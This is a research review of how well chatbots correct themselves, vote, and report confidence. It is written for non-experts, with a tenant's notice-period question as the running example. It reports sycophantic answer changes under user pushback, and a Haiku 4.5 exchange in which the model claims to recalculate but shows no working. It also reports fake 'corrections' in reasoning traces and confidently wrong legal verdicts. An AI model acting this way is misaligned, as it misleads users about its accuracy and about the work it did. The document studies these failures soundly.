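Gemini 3 Pro responded as a user would hope, but its net gain was only five questions. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers. It and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started out almost equally accurate, so a user could not have predicted this from accuracy alone. The wording mattered just as much as the model. When Saadat and Nemzer wrote "You are wrong!" instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 right answers to 49, while GPT-5.2 fell only to 114. A user can tell which kind of doubt her chatbot handles well only by testing it on questions whose answers she already knows.

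Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, added a control that the earlier experiments lacked. Some models change their answers even when nobody has objected, so Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation once with the user's challenge and once with only a request for the answer again, then counted the difference. Their eleven models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 short moral questions, "Are you sure?" was among the weakest challenges and shifted answers by less than three percentage points on average. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?".

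The moral questions have no answer key, so these figures measure how steady a model's answers are. A model that never changes its answer also never corrects a mistake. To measure accuracy, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models an arithmetic task. A small program repeatedly updates two counters, and the model has to say whether one counter ends above or below a threshold.

Two of the models behaved in opposite ways. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dropped wrong answers far more readily than right ones when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right", with a gap of 65 points after subtracting the control. It did this by redoing the calculation. It wrote out new calculations in 15 per cent of replies when asked only to give its answer again, but in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite challenges. Roughly nine in ten of the recalculations under those four challenges reached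 the correct answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without working through the problem again. In one exchange, it correctly said that the counter would end below 93.5, although it gave the value as 93 instead of 87. The user replied that they were fairly confident the value was larger. The model said it would recalculate more carefully, but it showed no calculation and changed its answer to 94. Someone who could not do the calculation would take this for a careful correction. When challenged this way, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. When asked only "Are you sure?", it gave up wrong answers more readily, so a user gets a better check from this model if she doesn't reveal her own guess.

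Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a complete calculation containing one planted error and asked whether it was sure. The model corrected 38 per cent of these calculations and abandoned only 4 per cent of error-free ones, so it distinguished between them fairly well. But when the same kind of wrong answer came without the calculation, the model corrected it more often, by about 41 percentage points after subtracting the control. The effect comes from only 19 problem settings, and Haiku 4.5 showed a weaker version of it. It is still a problem for self-critique, because readers are usually told to ask for working.

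The arithmetic test doesn't show whether the strongest models become more accurate when they revise their answers. In a pilot, Opus 5 answered 22 of 24 of the hardest arithmetic questions correctly, which left too few mistakes to study, and Huang and Zhang did not test GPT-6 Astra on the task. Both models may well correct themselves better than the models above, but the moral questions can't show whether they do.

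### Checking inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models do much of their work before reaching an answer, and this longer reasoning raises accuracy without requiring users to judge anything. Several studies have tried to measure only what the model does after it reaches an answer and before it replies.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark each place where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 94 per cent of the marks. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. If the tenant's chatbot wrote "30 days", then "wait, she has been there eighteen months", then "60 days", this method would record a correction. If the chatbot took the eighteen months into account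 before writing any figure, the method would record a right first answer.

Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90 per cent of the checks ended with the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Still, a small gain can be worth having, because two extra points remove a tenth of the errors of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, without any effort from the user. When Kang and colleagues cut the reasoning short after a few plausible answers appeared, they saved about a quarter of the text, and accuracy fell by up to 2.9 per cent.

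Kang and colleagues also asked why training on long, reflective reasoning improves models if the reflection changes so little. They built six training sets of equal length from correct solutions, cutting the reasoning off after the first possible answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Two small models scored about four points higher when trained on the most reflective set than when trained on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. They suspect that the extra reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

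Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), which compared the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the later ones. Excluding questions where both were right, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13 to 21 per cent of cases and a wrong answer with a right one in 1 to 7 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the small net gains that Kang and colleagues found. The two teams divide the reasoning differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues compare the model's first answer with its final one, which is the answer the user receives.

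Jiang and colleagues also inserted notes into the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, pointing out an early error. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases it made a fake correction, rewording the faulty step and then continuing as before. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64 per cent, and the model refused to correct anything in another 31 per cent of cases. True corrections fell below 5 per cent, even with a warning that no ordinary user could supply. A sentence in the reasoning such as "I made a mistake, let me fix that" is therefore poor evidence that the model has fixed anything.

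Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the final double-check that two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, often carry out after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Most of the checks repeated the same reasoning. The paper does give an example of a useful check. A geometry problem stated that part of a triangle had an area of 288, but the coordinates in the drawing code gave the whole triangle an area of 81. The model identified the conflict, worked out that the coordinates were only there to draw the figure, and started again without them.

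Chen and colleagues then tried to produce more checks like that one. They took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off the reasoning just after the mistake, and added instructions and examples about finding the cause of a failure, considering alternatives and changing strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 of the 62. This is encouraging, but the researchers needed the answer key to choose the cases. The experiment cannot show how many right answers the same instructions would turn wrong, or how many of the 62 a fresh attempt would have fixed. They also report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own reasoning more effectively, so their findings on the two older models may already be out of date.

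This evidence comes mainly from problems with one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) instead gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open-ended task of writing new trick questions in the style of a well-known psychological test. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. To be valid, a new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing question.

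On the first attempt, 23 per cent of the items were valid, and after the models reflected on their failures and tried again, the figure rose to 44 per cent. But other models had graded the first attempts, and only the failed items got a second try, so the score could not go down. If second tries had the same 23 per cent chance of success as the first, the total would have reached 41 per cent without any reflection. For the half of the sessions in which models had to invent items from scratch, the same calculation gives 31 per cent, and the actual result was 28 per cent. About four in five of the failures that the researchers classified recurred in the same form after reflection, often as one copied question followed by another. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

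### Feedback from outside the model

Revision is much more likely to succeed when it uses information the model did not already have. *CRITIC*, a 2023 paper by Zhibin Gou and colleagues, describes a standard method. The model drafts an answer, checks parts of it with a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and revises it based on the result. For example, a crash shows that a program has a fault even if the model had rated it correct. The user doesn't have to judge the answer, but she depends on the tool returning something relevant.

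In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) retested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 81 trivia questions that it had answered wrongly twice. Asking again in the same chat corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94 per cent of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62 per cent of those it kept getting right, so the option was not much use. When the user's message contained the correct answer, the model accepted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the phrasing.

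Tran then replaced the user's hint with a single sentence found by a keyword search and tested several small and medium-sized models. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of the stubborn errors. When it did not, they corrected at most 16 per cent, even under the most generous scoring, and changed up to 70 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones. Telling the two kinds of sentence apart requires an answer key. Tran also tried a filter that had no access to the answers, but it corrected few errors.

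The tenant's chatbot could have the same problem. If its search returns section 226-c, it gets the 60-day figure and the condition attached to it. But a web page about tenancies of under a year could lead it to drop a correct answer. The tenant would at least have a source to open, which she would not have if the chatbot critiqued its answer from memory.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can train a model to revise its answers instead of prompting a finished model to do so. Zhang describes two methods that use reinforcement learning. SCoRe trains a model over several turns of correction. S2R trains it to both verify and correct its answers, with rewards for individual steps as well as for the final result. Such training can legitimately use an answer key, because the key supplies rewards only during training and the user gets a model that revises without one.

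A better final score does not show that such training has improved a model's revisions, because the gain may come almost entirely from better first answers, as Kang and colleagues found with reflective training data. Better first answers help the user but give her no reason to ask for another round of critique. A fair test has to report separately how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, using questions the model did not see in training.

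Training can also aim to reduce regressions. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on artificial conversations in which a user expresses doubt, which reduced the model's loss of accuracy under challenge by about 60 per cent. Rewarding correct revisions requires questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming. A model that learned to correct itself in those subjects would still have to apply that habit to questions about notice periods.

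## Benchmark tests of voting, agreement and stated confidence

Voting needs no judgement from the user, because a program counts the answers and shows her the most common one. She benefits from any rise in accuracy, so voting seems the method most likely to give a non-expert a gain she can rely on. Early results were good. Wang and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 17 percentage points in 2022, according to Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). OpenAI reported that a vote over 64 samples raised o1's score from 74 to 83 per cent on a mathematics competition for school students.

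In the o1 test, the most common answer was right on more than 80% of questions. The harder test is on questions where the most common answer is often wrong.

### A higher average, with most questions worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in the GPQA science set. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. But the vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama.

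Both results can hold because large gains on a few questions can outweigh small losses on many. Suppose the right answer makes up 20 per cent of the samples and one wrong answer is more common. A large vote then cuts the chance of success from 20 per cent to almost nothing. If the right answer makes up 60 per cent of the samples, a large vote raises the chance to almost 100 per cent. With six questions of the first kind and four of the second, a single answer is right 36 per cent of the time on average and a large vote 40 per cent, even though voting lowers the chance of success on six of the ten questions. In Bahuguna's test, the worst-affected question lost 47 points for Qwen, while a few questions gained as much as 66.

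The tenant cannot tell which kind of question she is asking, so the relevant figure for her is the average, which rose. Counting harmed questions also gives a drop from 2 per cent to zero the same weight as a drop of 47 points, which makes voting look worse than it is for someone with one question to ask.

The rise from voting was fragile, though. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form predictions and tested those predictions on the other 151. On those 151, Qwen was right 31.8 per cent of the time with or without voting. Llama gained about five percentage points from voting, but its single answers were no more accurate than random guesses among four options.

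Results from models this small may not carry over to the systems most people use. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but the hosting service did not offer one of them, and the other two wrote more reasoning than the budget allowed.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang and colleagues tested two even smaller models, each with at most a billion parameters and able to run on a laptop or phone. They ran each model at normal precision and in a compressed form on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. The baseline was the answer a model gives when it always picks the likeliest next fragment of text. A vote over five samples corrected the baseline answer on 4 to 12.5 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and test, but it also replaced some right answers with wrong ones, which cancelled much of the benefit. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage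 points in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and test. In the eighth, compressed Qwen on MATH-500, voting changed 4 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 7 per cent from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 12.5 to 9.5 per cent.

In 80 to 90 per cent of the regressions, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. But such weak wins also made up between 47 and 84 per cent of all the votes held, so they are a less specific sign of trouble than they first appear. This weakens the case for keeping the first answer whenever the winner has so few votes.

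### Overriding the vote

When a majority vote may be wrong, a model can do more work on the question and overrule the vote if the new work supports a different answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this with three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Each model first took a majority vote over 16 samples, which was right 78.4 per cent of the time on average. Eight further attempts could then overrule the vote if enough of them agreed on one different answer, and Ma and Zhang varied the number required from five to eight.

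More reasoning from the same model had very little effect. At the loosest setting it changed the vote in 1 per cent of cases and added 0.74 points, and at the two strictest settings it changed nothing. When the original vote was wrong, the eight new attempts usually gave several different answers, but in 31 per cent of those cases at least five of them gave the same wrong answer again.

Results were better when the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer and a computer ran them. With five programs in agreement, this method produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. With six, it produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Running the code seems to matter. In a side test with one model, Ma and Zhang either ran a set of programs or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never changed a vote. The result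 is based on only five distinct questions, but it fits the earlier evidence that correction works best with information from outside the model.

The largest gains came from bringing in a more accurate model. The weakest model, R1-8B, scored 69.6 per cent when it voted alone, and letting Qwen3-30B override its answers raised the score to 83.6. But a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight attempts alone scored 84.0, so R1-8B's sixteen samples added nothing. When the second model was less accurate than the first, it introduced more errors than it corrected at the two looser settings.

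This helps a non-expert because she can choose a stronger model without judging any answer. Published test scores give a rough ranking, although a model that leads on competition mathematics may not lead on housing law. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43 per cent of the time. In the other cases, no method of picking among the samples could have found it.

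### Agreement as a warning

Low agreement between samples can still be a useful warning where voting adds little. A chatbot could also withhold its answer when too few samples agree.

Two earlier methods measure agreement in free text, where a program cannot just count matching answers. One is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. A language model groups samples that have the same meaning, so that "sixty days" and "at least 60 days' notice" count as one answer, and the method measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. In the version that only counts samples, if group *i* holds a share *p*ᵢ of them, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. It is zero when every sample agrees and rises as they divide more evenly. The tenant's ten answers, split six, three and one, give about 1.3 bits, while a split of nine to one would give about 0.5.

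SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, suits longer text. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. If the tenant's draft letter cites a court case and none of the other drafts supports the citation, the model has probably invented the case. Both methods depend on the model inventing something different each time.

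Mehta tested the strictest rule, unanimity, on agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. The agents answered 200 HotpotQA questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Mehta ran each agent ten times on every question and used those runs to work out what the results would be with three.

| Model | One run, % right | Vote over three, % right | All three agree, % right | Share of questions on which all three agree |
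|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gain to separate runs making the same bad early step, which can commit an agent to a wrong path. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained hardly anything.

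Most of the answers held back were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5's vote was right on 82.2 per cent of all questions, which implies that it was right on about 73 per cent of those where the runs disagreed. The equivalent figure is about 70 per cent for GPT-5 and about 62 per cent for Llama. A user who discarded every disputed answer from Claude would lose nearly three right answers for each wrong one, so she would do better to look those questions up.

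Disagreement in Mehta's data partly reflects how hard the question is. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the link between consistent behaviour and right answers disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. A researcher might count this against disagreement as a signal, but a non-expert has less reason to, because she cannot tell hard questions from easy ones and can use disagreement as a rough guide to difficulty.

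How much she learns depends heavily on the model. Bahuguna sorted the GPQA questions by the share of the 64 samples that backed the winning answer:

| Share of samples behind the winner | Qwen2.5-7B, % right | Llama-3-8B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 33.9 | 30.4 |
| 50 to 75% | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| 75 to 100% | 52.5 | 28.6 |

The answers Qwen's samples agreed on most were right more often than its others, but nearly half were still wrong. For Llama, agreement was no use in telling right answers from wrong ones. Bahuguna first explained this failure by saying that confidence does not track correctness on such questions, but later withdrew the explanation and now treats the failure as an open problem. Across 22 settings, using agreement to decide which questions needed a full vote saved samples but gave no meaningful gain in accuracy over voting every time.

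Agreement is much more informative to a user when the model is strong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing or translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the answers stayed. Highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for answers that varied.

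### Errors that repeat

In the same finance test, the warning missed most errors. Nearly 90 per cent of cases fell in the highly consistent group, so although its error rate was low, it contained 60 per cent of all errors. In more than three quarters of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect consistency only reduced the share of all cases that passed the filter and were wrong from 5.2 to 5.05 per cent.

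Mehta found a similar pattern using a different measure, the number of distinct sequences of actions an agent took over ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 per cent of its errors on questions where it had taken no more than two distinct sequences, compared with 25 per cent for Llama, the least consistent model. About three in ten of the consistent errors on hard questions were right answers in a form the scoring program rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

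As models improve, checking for agreement between samples may miss a larger share of their errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared errors that a model repeats across samples with errors that vary. As models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones remained as common or became more common. All four types of detector tested struggled with the repeated errors. The paper proposes adding evidence from the internal activity of a second model, which improved detection in three model families. A company running a chatbot might be able to use this method, but the chatbot's users could not.

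Someone who cannot judge a chatbot's answer could put the question to a chatbot from another company. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests models on rules with layers of exceptions, describes a person whom Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly marked as ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 got the case right every time. Asking either Claude model again would have made the mistake seem more credible, but asking GPT-5.4 would have shown that the models disagreed.

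But different models also share errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases that Zhang and colleagues could compare. If the two models had erred independently, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind.

### Asking how sure the model is

A user can get a confidence score by asking the model for one, which takes much less computation than a vote. Mehta compared the two signals on 100 of the HotpotQA questions, using five runs to measure agreement and asking the model after each run to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Mehta scored each signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Agreement scored 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. Stated confidence scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48 respectively. Combining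 the two signals did no better than agreement alone.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 short cases in Indian contract law through the websites and apps that the public uses. For each case, the chatbots had to give a verdict, name the law behind it and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a wrong verdict as a high-confidence error if the rating was 9 or 10.

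| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

The percentages in the last column combine how often a chatbot is wrong with how high its stated confidence is when it is wrong, while the counts separate the two. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or higher on all 19 of its errors, so a user who checked only answers rated below 9 would have caught none of them. ChatGPT rated 4 of its 7 errors that highly, but its average rating over all 60 cases was 9.4, so it gave high ratings almost routinely.

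The instructions probably raised the ratings, because they told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to deliver a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge this. An ordinary user might see more hedging.

When a model picks an option on a multiple-choice test, it gives each letter a probability, which is a possible guide to whether the answer is right, separate from the confidence the model states. Bahuguna recorded these probabilities for Qwen. Even samples that went against the most common answer typically favoured their own letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one, apparently because the model's earlier reasoning had settled the answer before it wrote the letter. Across the whole test, odds above about 22,000 to one were slightly more common for right answers than for wrong ones (82 against 76 per cent). Among samples for the same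 question, they did not detectably help in choosing which sample to believe.

### Critiques of confidence

Self-critique could in principle correct a model's stated confidence without changing its answer. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it rates at 70 per cent confidence. The measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

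A model can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to doubt. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Zong and colleagues therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as Mehta.

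In the first method, the model reviewed the question and its own reasoning, looked for ambiguities and gaps, and revised its confidence, for up to five rounds. This helped slightly on mathematics, but on factual questions it made both calibration and separation worse on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of multiple-choice factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 19.5 to 23.8 points after self-critique. As with revised answers, the model could check the facts only against its own memory.

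The second method, CritiCal, trains the model on critiques written by GPT-4o, which had the reference solution to each of 2,000 questions. GPT-4o compared the solution with the model's reasoning and explained whether the model's confidence had been too high or too low. On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, training cut Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 22.6 to 17.9 points and raised the separation score from 0.61 to 0.64. The gap did not change on simple factual questions. On mathematics it fell only from 60.9 to 58.8 points, so the confidence reported to the user was still very inaccurate.

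So critiques can improve stated confidence if they are written by someone who has the correct answers. In these tests, though, they only slightly improved how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what matters most to a non-expert, and the models tested are now old.

### Guessing and declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, so the user doesn't have to interpret a score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its questions cover fields that include law and health, and there are 3,000 of them, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

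Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had by then answered more of the questions correctly than any other model on the firm's list, but the published scores imply a rate of about 70 per cent for it, so answering many questions correctly and admitting ignorance are evidently separate skills.

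The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. It is easily misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. A model that knew 99 per cent of the answers and guessed wrongly at the rest would have a rate of 100 per cent but would rarely mislead its user. The user needs to know what share of the answers given are right, which can be estimated from the published scores. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68 per cent of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, so it was right on about 59 per cent of the questions and wrong on about 5 per cent.

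Excluding partial answers, about 93 per cent of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 76 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers overall, but a person who cannot check its answers would be misled more than four times as often. Both models should make fewer errors on everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis removed questions from the test that had become too easy.

### Using the signals without an expert

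The tenant could run a small vote by asking the same question in several new chats. She should not expect much from the majority answer, and choosing a more accurate model may help her more. Disagreements among the answers are more useful to her than the majority answer. If a strong model changes its figure when she rewords the question, she should look up the rule or ring the advice line before she packs.

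A low confidence rating is a reason to do the same, but a high one should not reassure her. If she can choose between chatbots and can't easily check their replies, she has good reason to prefer one that often declines to answer, and to ask somebody else when it does.

None of this catches an error that a model has firmly learned. John and colleagues included ten cases on Indian contract remedies that turned on a 2018 change in the law or related later developments. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, and all three did better on the other fifty cases. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer rule in what the models have learned, though they could not test this from outside the models. In one case, the law required at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity, which searches the web, gave a nonexistent seven-day period.

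A chatbot that had learned just as firmly that landlords always owe 30 days would probably give the tenant that figure in every new chat and rate its confidence as high.

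## Gains that appear only when an informed chooser picks the answer

When a chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples contain no right answer for anyone to pick. On many other questions, the right answer appears but too rarely to win a vote among the samples, so it helps only someone who can recognise it.

### How large the gap is

Bay and Yearick measured this gap in logs of repeated sampling released by other researchers. In one log, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered each MATH-500 question 256 times. The other logs come from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who drew up to 10,000 samples per question.

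| Model and test | One sample, % right | Vote, % right | At least one sample right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27 | 45 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93 | 97 | 100 |

On MATH-500, someone who always recognised a right answer would gain 61 points over a single sample. Voting gives any user 18 of those points, because a program can count the answers. Gaining the other 43 requires a person or system that can tell which answer is right. Drawing more samples does not help much, since voting accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples. An informed chooser would not have to read all 256 samples, though, because a typical question produced only about thirteen different answers.

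The gap is much smaller on school arithmetic. Voting captures 10 of the 23 points available to Llama-3-8B and 4 of the 7 available to Llama-3-70B. All three models are old and small, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### How much of it is luck

Coverage also counts lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice tests. They are rarer when the answer is a number or a formula, but a sample can still reach the right number by bad reasoning.

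Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured a related kind of luck. They trained the same model five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and had each version answer 240 new problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a version got it right at least twice. Picking the best version for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over using the best single version throughout.

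They then shuffled each problem's 80 results among the five versions, which removes any real difference between them. The shuffled results still showed an average gap of 9.6 points, because a version that does well on a problem by chance appears to be better suited to it. When they picked versions using half of the attempts and scored them on the other half, the gap shrank to 2 points. Their test would detect a true gap of about 5 points only half the time, so it could have missed modest differences.

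These figures compare versions of a model, so they cannot be subtracted from Bay and Yearick's 43 points. Someone can pick out a right answer that appears only once or twice in 256 samples, but its presence is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem, and a user should not expect a cleverer method to get it reliably.

### Letting a model choose

A model can also act as the chooser, and this sometimes closes most of the gap. Sunkaraneni and colleagues, whose proof about weak judges appeared earlier, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. GPT-5.4 nano, a small, recent model, wrote eight patches for each task. Model critics rejected the patches they judged faulty, and further model calls compared the remaining patches in pairs. None of these models had access to the hidden tests that determine whether a patch works.

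A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks, and at least one of the eight patches worked on 79.0 per cent. The patch the models chose worked on 76.4 per cent, so a user who cannot read code would gain 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that perfect selection would add. In 89 per cent of the remaining failures, none of the eight patches worked, so a specialist could not have chosen much better. On the harder questions in a mathematics test, the same approach raised accuracy from 48.8 to 71.2 per cent and clearly beat voting. At least one attempt was correct on 75.0 per cent of those questions.

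The benefit is less clear when computation is held equal. The cheapest version of the software system solved 75.5 per cent of tasks at $0.97 per task. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, has a reported score of 76.4 per cent at $1.05 per task. The costs come from different set-ups, but a user might do equally well by using the larger model and skipping the selection.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues used models as judges to compare patches written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B. Giving the judges access to the rest of the project's code raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent, with the same patches in both cases. Even with that access, the judges recovered only 40 per cent of the possible gain. In some other tests, using a poor judge gave worse results than no selection.

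Selection did much worse in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026). On its harder test, 16 samples included a right answer for 68.9 per cent of problems, but a weighted vote returned one for only 38.0 per cent. The gap between these two rates was 22 points with 8 samples and 31 with 16. When only one sample was right, the vote returned it about 5 per cent of the time. Trained checkers, critic models and combinations of them helped in some settings, but all stayed far below the rate at which the samples included a right answer.

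A model has even less to go on when nothing in the candidates shows which is right. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had models predict a particular person's position on an issue. When Gemini Flash listed several possibilities, almost four on average, the right one was among them in 73.2 per cent of cases. The model picked it in only 34.8 per cent of those cases, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick from four. Its overall accuracy was lower than when it gave just one answer. The model had no calculation to redo or code to run, and the best-informed chooser would be the person whose opinion it was guessing.

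### Specialists as choosers

Mathematics shows clearly what specialists add, because they can usually agree on whether a proof works. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and 212 of its answers passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous.

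| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A non-expert who trusted Aletheia's approval would have accepted about fourteen unusable answers for each good one. The approval may still have been informative. If a model can solve very few of the problems it attempts, most of the answers that even a good checker approves will be wrong, just as most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. Feng and colleagues do not report grades for the 488 answers that Aletheia held back, so its skill as a checker is unknown.

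The check helped the mathematicians, who could not have read 700 proofs. Most of the initial graders did not specialise in the relevant areas, and their job was to narrow the pile quickly, at the risk of some mistakes. They cut it to 27 answers, which specialists then examined, consulting outside experts where needed. The longest step was finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one point the team counted nine apparently new solutions, but further searching reduced that to five. A non-expert could not have done any of this from the proofs alone.

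A more careful checker did far better in *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The system attempted 18 research projects proposed by specialists. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. It accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it examined, and the specialists accepted all 17, so the model's approval of its own work was reliable in this configuration.

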